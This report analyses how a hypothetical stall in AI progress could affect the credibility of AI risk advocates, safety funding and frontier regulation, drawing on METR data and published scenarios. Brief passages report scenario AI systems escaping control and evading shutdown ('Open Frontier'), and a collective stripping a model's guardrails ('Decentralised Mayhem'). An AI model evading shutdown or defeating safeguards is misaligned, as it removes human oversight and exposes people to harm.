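# Loss of credibility and backlash against AI risk advocates if AI progress stalls

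## What a scaling stall is and why it would make warnings look wrong

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and the heads of some AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and have asked governments for rules or restraint. Much of the urgency comes from how fast the systems have improved, which makes the danger seem near. If the systems then stopped improving for five years and no catastrophe came, the people who gave the warnings would look foolish to many who had listened. Governments would have to decide whether to keep the agencies and laws they had created partly because of the warnings. Fast progress might later return, and somebody would then have to warn again.

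AI progress has not stalled as of December 2026, and on several measures it is speeding up. A stall is still hypothetical, but some people are planning for one. How useful their plans are depends a lot on exactly how they define a stall.

### Scaling, and what would count as a stall

Scaling means building AI with ever more computing power, data and money. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, cites estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, for a combined gain of 12 to 15 times a year. Models have become more capable as these inputs have grown, but no theory guarantees that this will continue. CFG notes that progress could plateau if compute, data, algorithms, capital or system design reaches a limit.

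People often say "scaling" when they mean only pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Developers also scale reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards the model for good results, and inference, the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. In late 2024, news reports described trouble with the next models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and many in the industry decided that scaling up models was finished. *Is AI progress slowing down?* (Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor) called that conclusion premature, and this turned out to be right. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates why one kind of scaling is a poor guide to overall progress. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, were about equally good at predicting unseen data, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of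 the difference came from reinforcement learning.

A scaling stall is a period of years in which increasing computing power, data and money together brings little or no gain in what the best AI systems can do. One disappointing model or one company falling behind is not a stall.

Most people would look first at a model's time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that the model is likely to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs for the task. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them.

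*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Arithmetic on these figures shows how different a slowdown and a stall would look. The five-year doubling time in the last row is an arbitrary stand-in for a stall.

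| Doubling time | Now | One year on | Two years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (current pace) | 27 hours | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| 7 months (2019 to 2025 pace) | 27 hours | about 90 hours | about 290 hours |
| 5 years (a stall) | 27 hours | about 31 hours | about 36 hours |

After two years at the older pace, models would handle tasks ten times as long as today's. That would disappoint anyone who had extrapolated the newer pace, because the tasks would be less than a ninth as long as they expected, but only the last row of the table describes a stall.

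A real stall would be harder to read. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If that is right, "hitting the wall" has no exact meaning. Scores on a test that models have nearly mastered will also level off even if the models keep improving. In May 2026, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A scenario should therefore name the measure that stops rising. It should probably also include a dispute over that measure, with the people who warned pointing to whatever is still rising.

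### A crash, slow adoption and a pause

In a market crash, share prices and investment collapse, but models can go on improving. The conditions for this may already exist. The AI100 panel, a group of experts that Stanford convenes every five years, wrote in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way". The panel also attributed more than 15% of the US stock market's gains in 2025 to the chipmaker Nvidia alone, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. A crash could cause a stall by cutting off capital, and a stall would give investors a strong reason to pull out. But if a crash came without a stall, the public might conclude that AI had been a bubble while any danger from it kept growing.

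Slow adoption is a gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the technology behind the web was mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but took another one to two decades to realise its potential. Someone whose work AI has barely touched may think that progress has stopped when it has not. People could also miss a real stall, because companies would go on putting existing models to new uses for years. Fraud, job losses and other everyday harms could grow during that time even if the best models did not improve.

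In a stall, developers are trying as hard as they can and failing, which is much more awkward than a deliberate pause for anyone who said they were about to succeed. In a pause, governments or developers choose to hold back. Progress may slow just as much, but everyone knows why, and the people who asked for the pause can say the world took their advice. Capability may also build up behind a partial limit. Lorica describes two problems Anthropic sees with a cap on pretraining: companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the time to find better training methods.

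### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a possible future so that people can test plans against it, while a forecast gives the probability of an outcome and can be checked against what happens. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and the same chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her guess was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours falls inside her range, but the comparison is rough because METR used a newer set of tasks.

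Organisations have published several stall scenarios, which should be judged by whether their steps are plausible, not by whether a stall happens. A scenario fails if, for example, a government in it closes an agency for reasons that would not persuade a real government. A scenario can be worth writing even if a stall is unlikely, because a one-in-ten chance is enough to make a safety agency's director wonder what would happen to the budget.

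### The parties

Risk advocates are people and organisations that publicly warn of catastrophic harm from advanced AI and push for rules or restraint. Their best-known texts date from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause giant experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

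Some AI companies also warn about the technology they build and sell, which makes people suspicious of them even when progress is fast. Narayanan and colleagues argue that industry insiders' predictions tend to follow their commercial interests. Their example is Ilya Sutskever, who had reason to promote scaling when he was at OpenAI, which needed to raise money, and reason to talk about scaling's limits once he ran a start-up with far less capital.

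Governments run AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test advanced models and study their risks. Regulators write and enforce frontier rules, meaning laws, orders and codes that apply only to the most capable general-purpose models or their developers. Donors, mostly foundations and wealthy individuals, pay for much of the advocacy and much of the safety research outside companies and governments.

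Some critics think the harms AI already does should come first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes the moderate case that the danger from future systems is real and developers must eventually deal with it, but that it is remote and other problems are more urgent. Its argument relied on a claim, made during the perceived slowdown of 2025, that scaling had hit a wall, and later models have made that claim out of date. Gebru and Bender (2026) don't rely on any such claim. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they object that talk of "rogue models" blames products for what companies did. The merit of that objection doesn't depend on whether progress stalls, but a stall would change how many people want to hear it.

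### Why a harm may fail to appear

A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not arrive in the period the audience thought the warning covered. By this definition, a warning can be a false alarm even if the person who gave it was not mistaken.

Perhaps the harm was never going to happen, because AI of the feared kind is impossible or turns out to be harmless. Somebody may have prevented it by testing models, fixing faults or enforcing rules. Or it may only be delayed, because it depends on a capability that the stall has postponed. In all three cases, an onlooker sees no catastrophe during the stall.

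An example with invented numbers shows how little that observation settles. Before the stall, an onlooker might give a 20% chance to a catastrophe within five years, 30% to a later one, 10% to successful prevention and 40% to no danger at all. Five years without a catastrophe rule out the first possibility. The other three add up to 80%, so each grows by a quarter, to 37.5% for a later catastrophe, 12.5% for prevention and 50% for no danger. The probability of no danger has risen by ten percentage points, but the odds of no danger against a later catastrophe are still four to three.

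That may be too kind to the people who warned, because the stall is also evidence. A long stall is presumably more likely if dangerous AI is impossible than if it is merely difficult. If it is twice as likely, the onlooker should end at about 67% for no danger, 25% for delay and 8% for prevention. That is a large and fair shift towards the sceptics, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that the catastrophe is still coming, so it doesn't justify the conclusion many people would draw, that the warnings were nonsense.

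A careful observer can sometimes tell whether precautions prevented harm, because safety testing leaves records from which a specialist might work out which accidents did not happen. But outsiders often cannot see the records that matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, giving as its reason that it wanted to avoid helping competitors. A company that wanted to prove in 2030 that its precautions had averted something might run into the same difficulty. Delay is even harder to confirm than prevention, since the clearest proof would be the return of fast progress, which would leave little time for warning.

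### Why plan for a stall that has not come

Evidence from late 2026 mostly points away from a stall. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and no sign of a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. The time-horizon trend also held up when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty about human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The pace of progress is therefore better established than the horizon estimate of 27 hours.

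The progress is uneven, however. Epoch AI, a research group, found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's results were weaker on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, although the newest models had climbed from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" within a year.

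In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives Naam's real-world figures as roughly 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly off. OpenAI's figure still rose between June and October, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied, so these data are not evidence of a stall. They do suggest that a stall could begin if the easy gains on checkable tasks run out before models become good at other tasks.

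Scaling could also stall because its inputs run short. The AI100 panel thinks scaling is running out of new high-quality data and computing for the largest models costs too much. It expects progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously did, but he still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

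None of this makes a stall likely in the next year or two. The main reason to plan for one is that people are making their most urgent warnings now, while progress is fastest. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without human help) perhaps less than a year away, and that everyone would then probably die. If progress stopped in 2027, it would be too late to reword published warnings like this one.

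## What published stall scenarios say about safety work and regulation

Several institutions have described in some detail what the world might look like in 2030 if AI progress slows or stops. They wrote mainly for policymakers, who would then have to decide what to do with safety agencies and rules for frontier AI. None of the scenarios describes a stall damaging the credibility of the people who warned of catastrophe. Safety research thrives in one scenario and is cut back in two others, and only one scenario includes new warnings after progress resumes.

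The oldest of these stall scenarios is "AI Disappoints", one of five that the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit and published in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*. Its replacement, *AI Scenarios 2030* (GO-Science, 2026), produced with the UK AI Security Institute, has two slowdown scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, includes "The Plateau", which has two alternative endings. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes "Progress Stalls".

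"Slowdown" means different things in different scenarios. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and succeed half the time on software tasks of about four hours. That is a true scaling stall, but public models have since reached up to 27 hours by METR's figures, so a stall that began now would start from a much higher level. In "Slow Burn", progress slows only after 2028, and even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, which would disappoint investors but is hardly a stall. Some of the dates have also proved wrong. "AI Disappoints" has an "AI bust" in 2025, and in "The Plateau" capabilities level off by late 2026. These errors matter less than whether the steps that follow are plausible.

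### Who loses credibility

In "AI Disappoints", companies delay several high-profile systems because of accuracy problems. Investors pull out, which causes a brief financial crisis, and the media mock AI companies for over-promising. Some firms then hide the AI in their products in case it puts off customers. GO-Science adds that breakthroughs may come in the 2030s, but the disappointments of the 2020s "will not be forgotten easily".

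All of this resentment is about products that did not work. People who thought companies had exaggerated what AI could do could easily conclude that they had also exaggerated its dangers, particularly if the companies had made both claims, but nobody in the scenario does. Individual essayists, not these institutions, predict that risk advocates would be discredited.

The closest description of such a loss of credibility is a sentence in another 2023 scenario, "AI Disrupts the Workforce". The scenario is not a stall, since its capability score is four out of five. Its AI systems are very good at particular jobs but less impressive in general, so people voice concerns about existential risk less often than in the early 2020s. The public is angry about unemployment and poverty, and worries much less about whether the systems are safe. By contrast, in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a company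 launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, and a growing number of experts raise existential concerns.

In GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, the amount of talk about catastrophe depends largely on how general the systems look. GO-Science offers no evidence for this, so it is best treated as an assumption. If it is right, risk advocates could lose their audience in a stall even if nobody attacks them. Being ignored is probably easier to recover from than being discredited, so a scenario writer should decide which of the two happens.

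In "A Bright Winter", the milder ending of "The Plateau", a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any earlier public model, and gets only modest gains. Its chief executive makes an offhand remark about a new "AI winter", AI shares plunge and many start-ups fold. The feared AI-designed bioweapon never appears. Özcan and colleagues give two reasons: biological models still cannot accurately simulate specific viral mutations, and new international protocols have made the biological supply chain more secure. People would surely argue over which mattered more, with some saying that the biosecurity warnings were hysterical and others that the precautions had worked. The scenario does not include this dispute, and AI becomes "just another tool in society's toolkit".

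In GO-Science's "Open Frontier" scenario, progress at the frontier slows, but operators still sometimes lose control of AI systems, which go on to gather resources and evade shutdown. Some of these systems cause service outages. This is roughly what many risk advocates have warned about, so a slowdown need not make their warnings look wrong. GO-Science does not say whether anyone in the scenario gives the advocates credit.

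Any public hostility in these scenarios is directed at AI rather than at risk advocates. In "Slow Burn", populist parties campaign against the use of AI. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the darker ending of "The Plateau", a wave of cyberattacks turns people against the entire AI sector, including companies unconnected to the model responsible. Risk advocates might therefore find it easier to get people to listen during a stall than is usually assumed, although people who dislike AI for taking jobs or spreading lies may have little interest in catastrophic risks.

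### Safety research: more time or less money

The two UK sets of scenarios differ on safety research. In "AI Disappoints", slow progress gives researchers time to make several breakthroughs. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", investment cutbacks constrain safety researchers' work. GO-Science does not say how large the cutbacks are or who makes them. They presumably come from companies and investors, because the scenarios exclude new UK government action.

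A stall could easily both give safety researchers more time and reduce their funding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people work on a safety problem and that dangerous AI would arrive in two years without a stall. They would put in 200 person-years by then. A five-year stall would give them seven years, so even if funders cut the team to 50 people for the whole period, it would put in 350 person-years. The stall would result in less total work than no stall only if the cut exceeded about 71%.

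This arithmetic favours the optimistic version, but it assumes that a year of work during the stall is as useful as a year at the frontier, which may not be true. In the outlook for "Slow Burn", GO-Science suggests that developers may eventually get past the slowdown with new model architectures that rely less on scaling. Methods designed for the old architecture might then work badly on the new one, and experienced researchers who had left for other jobs would not all come back. A scenario should therefore specify how many researchers kept their jobs, what they learned, and whether it still applies after the restart.

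It is also hard to judge from the 2026 scenarios how much harm the cutbacks would do. Both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" include them, but security scores four out of five in "Slow Burn" and two in "Open Frontier". Most of the difference seems to come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In "Open Frontier", these nearly match the best closed models, and users can easily remove their safeguards. In "Slow Burn", defences mostly keep up with attacks despite the cutbacks.

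Neither ending of "The Plateau" follows the funding of safety research, probably because of an assumption the Centre for Future Generations made when selecting its scenarios. The Centre considered whether a reliable method exists for making AI share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work. It treated this question as less critical in futures where AI does not automate AI research, because the systems would be less capable and less able to act on their own. That is a reasonable judgement about danger during the plateau. But if progress might resume, the plateau would also give researchers their best chance to find such a method, and the scenario does not cover whether they use it.

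### What happens to the rules

In "AI Disappoints", which has the clearest account of the politics, several prominent cases of misuse make people distrust AI, and the public calls for better regulation and safety. GO-Science thinks a slowdown could make it easier for countries to agree on rules, but could also lead policymakers to give the issue lower priority. Both could well happen, since governments often find it easiest to agree on issues that are no longer a priority for them.

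The warning about deprioritising appears in a list of policy considerations after the story. No government neglects anything in the story itself, because both UK sets of scenarios follow a rule that excludes new UK government interventions, so that officials can use the scenarios to test their own ideas. GO-Science acknowledges that it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. The rule suits policy testing, but it excludes the events that matter most here, such as a decision to close the UK AI Security Institute or to repeal a UK law on frontier models.

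A little evidence on what the public might want comes from Thinks, a research company that took 32 people in three locations through two workshops on the 2023 scenarios. They preferred "AI Disappoints" to the other four because it did not frighten them. Some thought that constraints and safety could be relaxed somewhat in that world to get more out of AI, while others wanted to go slowly and keep safety first. The sample is tiny, and the participants were reacting to a summary of a future rather than living in it. Still, some participants' wish to relax constraints conflicts with the public call for regulation in the scenario. A stall scenario could reasonably include both views.

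In "Decentralised Mayhem", governments first refuse to regulate AI and then overreact. FrontierAI's big training run succeeds in mid-2027, and four months later a fictional rival, OmniAI, releases an open-weight model of similar ability. Civil society groups renew their calls for regulation, but governments, especially in the EU, are unconvinced. They rely on open-weight models to bring AI into public services while protecting sensitive data, and they do not want to give the models up because their populations are ageing and health costs are rising. They never argue that earlier warnings proved false. Stalls may well weaken regulation by giving governments time to become dependent on the technology.

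After hackers use the model to attack companies and local governments, the US, the EU and China hurriedly pass matching laws that ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The largest public models in the scenario had used more than ten times that much computation by mid-2026, two years earlier. The laws do not remove the copies already in circulation.

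In "Open Frontier," rules fail in another way. Western countries keep their regulatory frameworks, but these have little effect on the leading Chinese systems, which have become the default in most of the world outside the US and Europe.

"Progress Stalls", a scenario by Hobbs and colleagues, describes what AI can and cannot do in 2030. It does not discuss how a stall would affect rules for frontier AI, safety institutes, safety research or the people who had warned about AI risk. Their "Progress Slows" scenario leaves out the same things. Policy appears only as a possible cause of a stall. A government might stall AI deliberately or by accident, or public caution might hold back development and adoption.

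The "Progress Stalls" scenario covers both a technical stall and a deliberate pause, although the two would leave risk advocates in very different positions. AI systems in 2030 might be identical in both cases, which is presumably why a paper about capabilities does not separate them. A political scenario based on "Progress Stalls" would need to specify the cause.

The OECD does not predict whether rules would survive a stall. It describes the four trajectories as a baseline for analysing future developments and their impacts, and leaves others to work out those impacts. The OECD also says the work contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

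### Whether anyone notices a restart

Only "Decentralised Mayhem" gives a month-by-month account of AI progress restarting. Policymakers treat FrontierAI's breakthrough in mid-2027 as an isolated success and largely overlook its implications. Rival firms hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn how the breakthrough was made. Worried about misuse, OmniAI withholds the software that turns its new model into a reliable agent and adds guardrails against malicious retraining. By December, a research collective has broken the guardrails without making the model worse. OmniAI issues urgent warnings and asks for cybersecurity upgrades around the world, but few take it seriously, and attacks follow.

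Özcan and colleagues give no reason why so few people listen to OmniAI, so the text does not support reading this as a cry-wolf effect. The plateau has also lasted less than a year when FrontierAI breaks through, which is hardly long enough for the public to decide that a generation of experts was wrong. People may remember earlier false alarms, resent hearing about the danger from the company that released the model, or not want to pay for the upgrades. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, so a writer who borrows this episode should pick one and show how it leads people to ignore the warning.

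The 2026 UK scenario set describes a restart of AI progress in its outlook to 2040. GO-Science suggests that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be surprised by sudden breakthroughs later, though it also allows that organisations might use the extra time to prepare. The suggestion about new architectures offers a plausible reason for the surprise, because an agency that watches for bigger data centres and training runs could miss an advance that needs less scaling. The outlook for "Open Frontier" includes the possibility that transformative AI may arrive within the decade, but does not address whether anyone would anticipate it.

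In its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science advises policymakers to consider keeping the UK's AI skills and infrastructure through a slowdown, in case significant progress returns after 2030. The same argument applies to the people and equipment needed to test dangerous models, but GO-Science does not extend its advice to them. On safety, it asks only that governments not neglect existing issues such as disinformation.

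"Progress Stalls" does not include a restart of AI progress. Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. This comparison makes a stall look permanent. AI's own "winters" would have been a better guide to what might come next, because all of them ended, but Hobbs and colleagues mention them only as evidence that innovation can dry up.

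### Why the method leaves reputations out

Most of these scenarios began as combinations of a few big unknowns. For the 2023 set, GO-Science listed 27 factors that were both important and uncertain, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and the geopolitical context. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, such as more safe and less safe, which made 32 possible combinations. Staff checked each outcome against every other and threw out combinations that made no sense. Experts voted on the 13 that remained, and GO-Science wrote up five as stories. More than 70 experts contributed through workshops and reviews. The 2026 set kept the framework but made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption.

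The Centre for Future Generations used a similar method. It narrowed 25 yes-or-no factors to nine, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It then used feedback from 20 experts to revise these into the final five.

A factor survives this selection process if it helps determine where AI goes and does not depend too heavily on the other factors. The reputation of risk advocates meets both criteria poorly, because it mostly results from what AI does and affects AI only later and indirectly, through budgets and laws. The Centre for Future Generations explicitly removed factors that were too far along the causal chain or too near its start. One factor it removed was "public backlash", defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress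 completely. Its published factors did not include a backlash against the people who warned about AI.

A scenario's end date also matters, because credibility depends on what happens when somebody gives a warning, years pass, and somebody has to give another one. A description of the world in 2030 can include the disappointment but has no room for the second warning. "The Plateau" includes a second warning because it goes year by year and splits into two endings.

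The choice of experts and questions also mattered. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine people chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and would have a lot to lose in a stall. All eight questions were about what AI would be able to do, how much human help it would need, and when.

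These publications are not independent evidence against a backlash. The Centre for Future Generations took the UK's use of the same method as support for its own choice, and Hobbs and Docherty gave it feedback on its scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute worked on the 2026 UK scenarios, and the OECD interviewed one of the institute's staff. People who share methods and advisers are likely to miss the same things. The publications also give no probabilities for their scenarios.

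The published scenarios leave out arguments about credibility, but the 2023 set includes a method that can help fill the gap. GO-Science recommends testing a proposed policy in every scenario by asking what would make it easier or harder to deliver, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain or lose, and what to change now. Suppose the proposal is to keep the AI Security Institute's funding level until 2030. In "AI Disappoints", public demand for safety helps the case for funding, but voters care more about climate change and officials may have moved on. A minister could call the institute a relic of the hype, while its director could point to the research breakthroughs. In "Slow Burn", a market correction has made any spending harder to defend, but progress could suddenly restart, which is a good reason to keep a team that could recognise it.

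### The scenarios compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the authors did not address the point.

| Scenario | Who loses credibility | Safety funding | Rules | Is a restart noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI Disappoints", GO-Science, written 2023 | AI companies, for over-promising | Not stated; researchers make breakthroughs | Public wants better regulation; policymakers may deprioritise it; new UK action excluded | Not stated; breakthroughs possible in the 2030s |
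| "Slow Burn", GO-Science, 2026 | Not stated; many people oppose AI | Investment cutbacks constrain research | Not stated; new UK action excluded | Perhaps not; breakthroughs may surprise institutions |
| "Open Frontier", GO-Science, 2026 | Not stated | Investment cutbacks constrain research | Western rules have little hold over Chinese systems; new UK action excluded | Not stated; transformative AI possible within the decade |
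| "The Plateau: A Bright Winter", Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated; investors desert AI companies | Not stated | International biosecurity protocols; frontier rules not stated | No restart by 2029 |
| "The Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem", Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | The whole AI sector, after the attacks | Not stated; spending on cybersecurity rises | Governments resist, then hastily ban open publication of large models | Policymakers largely overlook it; few heed OmniAI's warnings |
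| "Progress Stalls", Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, except as a possible cause of the stall | No restart by 2030 |

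## Who would be blamed after a stall

The institutional scenarios don't cover the reputations of risk advocates, so anyone writing a stall scenario has to decide whom people will blame. Essayists have variously argued that people would blame the advocates, the AI companies, both or neither. Most of these essayists were considering a market crash, or dangerous AI arriving later than expected. Hardly any were considering a scaling stall, so a scenario writer can't simply copy their conclusions.

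### Blame for the people who warned

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, described the problem in 2023, when prominent scientists and company heads had just signed warnings of extinction from AI. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. If so, by 2028 people would have seen many benefits from AI, along with the everyday harms AI ethics researchers had been warning about, possibly somewhat worse than expected, but nothing close to a catastrophe. The furore of 2023 would look a bit silly, and people would compare it to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on population and scarce resources that many remember as a false prophecy.

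In 2028 the world would only be entering the period of greatest risk. Political leaders would remember how silly people had looked the last time, just when advocates most needed their support. Politicians who had spoken up in 2023 would have an embarrassing record to explain, and they could easily say that the experts had misled them. Ó hÉigeartaigh also expected the ethics researchers to look vindicated, so any credit that risk advocates lost might go to people with different priorities.

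In his sketch, AI keeps improving, but not enough to threaten everyone. A real stall would probably make the advocates look worse, because they couldn't keep pointing to impressive new systems.

Piper (2024), then a journalist at Vox, imagined that the next round of very expensive models might fail to solve the problems that would justify their cost. Companies would then improve existing products, and the press would lose interest. She thought this would greatly change attitudes to AI safety, although it should not. The basic case for safety does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. As she puts it, AI able to reason as well as people, and much faster, is probably possible and would be worth a lot of money, but releasing it would be dangerous because nobody knows how to supervise it.

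Piper thinks many people take "AI safety" to mean the claim that superintelligence will arrive within a few years. If it doesn't, she expects them to conclude that nobody needed AI safety. She adds that the people she knows who worry about AI often hope for slower progress because it would give them time to work on the problem. A stall could therefore discredit advocates even if they had hoped for one. Her account of public opinion is an impression, not a survey result, but the confusion she describes is understandable because many prominent warnings have come with short timelines.

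### Leicht's argument about borrowed trust

The most detailed account of how advocates could lose credibility is *Bubble Politics*, an August 2025 essay by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy. Leicht first argues that AI investment is fragile. Investors can't bet directly on "AI being a big deal". They can only buy chips, data centres and shares in companies whose fortunes loosely follow AI progress, and many of these bets conflict. For example, investors are backing both Gulf states that want to run AI for the whole world and other countries that want to run their own. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, investors will sell the losing bets. AI companies also rely on government support for permits, energy and favourable copyright rules. If politicians lose enthusiasm, investors will worry and sell, which will make politicians even less enthusiastic. Many shareholders already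 suspect a bubble and may be quick to sell.

Leicht expects that AI itself would keep improving even if all this happened. He thinks the leading developers would survive with lower valuations and somewhat less computing power.

AI policy experts would be blamed. Most of them earned officials' trust by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than the mainstream expected. To make that case, they kept presenting the most impressive test results and investment figures, and avoided publicly expressing pessimism about progress. Officials keep memos and meeting notes, and would reread them after a stall.

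Leicht expects four consequences for policy:

1. The people who have been best at getting officials to take AI seriously lose credibility.
2. Policies that promote AI lose credibility too, because environmentalists, copyright advocates and unions can say that the government was chasing Silicon Valley's fantasies.
3. Ambitious safety policy suffers, because belief in catastrophic risks often requires belief in very fast progress. It was already short of allies, since the right dislikes regulation and the left distrusts predictions from Silicon Valley.
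4. Populist attacks on AI become more attractive, because politicians can wave away serious claims about its effects.

The second and fourth would hurt companies at least as much as risk advocates. Leicht calls AI developers "arguably most exposed", since they made the most optimistic predictions on the biggest platforms. His essay is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a backlash would target advocates in particular.

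Leicht's account may understate the danger, because its experts lose trust even though they are still right about AI, whereas in a scaling stall they would have been wrong about the pace. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a legislator starts at even odds on whether an expert has real insight or just says "faster" every year. An expert with insight gets each year's call right 80% of the time, and one who always says "faster" is right half the time. After four correct calls, the legislator is 87% confident that the expert has insight. One miss lowers this to 72%, undoing about two correct calls. If the expert keeps predicting fast progress through a five-year stall, confidence falls to 6%. Most of the damage comes from repeating the forecast after the stall has begun, so a scenario should specify how soon the experts change their minds.

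The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 model in August 2025 was a small test of these ideas. Leicht writes that policymakers were already asking him and his colleagues whether the model was a flop and what that meant for AI. But the best-known critic, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, directed his criticism at OpenAI. Marcus, who had argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, told Fortune (2025) that GPT-5 "was sold, basically, as AGI" (artificial general intelligence) "and it just isn't".

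Risk advocates' warnings were re-examined too, though more gently. MIT Technology Review included the advocates in a package of stories on "hype correction". The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for the package, and wrote in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that it was "a weird time to be an AI doomer". The interviewees were still worried. Newer models soon ended talk of a slowdown, so the episode shows only how the first few months of a stall might go.

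### Blame for the companies

In the GO-Science scenario "AI Disappoints", the media mock companies for over-promising. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who has worked with the protest group Stop AI, thinks a crash would also be one of the best chances there will be to restrict AI companies.

Ellen reasons that funding would dry up, the media would turn on the companies, and their executives would be too distracted to lobby well. For a short time, groups with existing grievances could win, including artists, environmentalists, exploited workers, whistleblowers and people fighting deepfakes. They could push for limits on computing power, bans on scraping data, worker protections and product liability. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (Ellen, 2024), which discusses the same idea, suggests making developers get approval before they release a model, with independent auditors checking the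 safety tests.

Ellen concedes that rules aimed at AGI would be harder to pass, because the public would no longer believe AGI was possible. He thinks this hardly matters, since enough ordinary restrictions would make general-purpose models very hard to sell. One person who replied to him was more hopeful, and wanted to use the lull in lobbying to secure international treaties and controls on large models. Ellen's concession is a good reason to doubt that this would work, because people who have stopped believing in AGI would see little need for a treaty to control it.

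Other critics doubted that the companies would weaken. The largest AI developers have rich owners or backers, and a bigger firm could buy any that failed. Ellen accepted another objection, that a crash would leave a glut of cheap computing power. The remaining researchers, free of pressure to ship products, might use it to invent more efficient kinds of AI. The best time to pass restrictions could therefore also be when someone finds a way out of the stall. The glut would not last long, because AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years.

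In *After the AI Crash*, Asad Ramzanali (2026), who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, makes a more conventional case to the US Congress. He distinguishes two kinds of crash. In a sectoral bust like that of 2000, most of the harm falls on the technology industry, though it can still be severe. Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs in the dot-com bust, and the Nasdaq fell by 80% and took 15 years to recover. In an economy-wide crash like that of 2008, losses spread through debt that few people understand. Pension funds and insurers have lent for data centres, and the big chip, cloud and AI companies own parts of one another, so trouble at one could quickly reach the rest.

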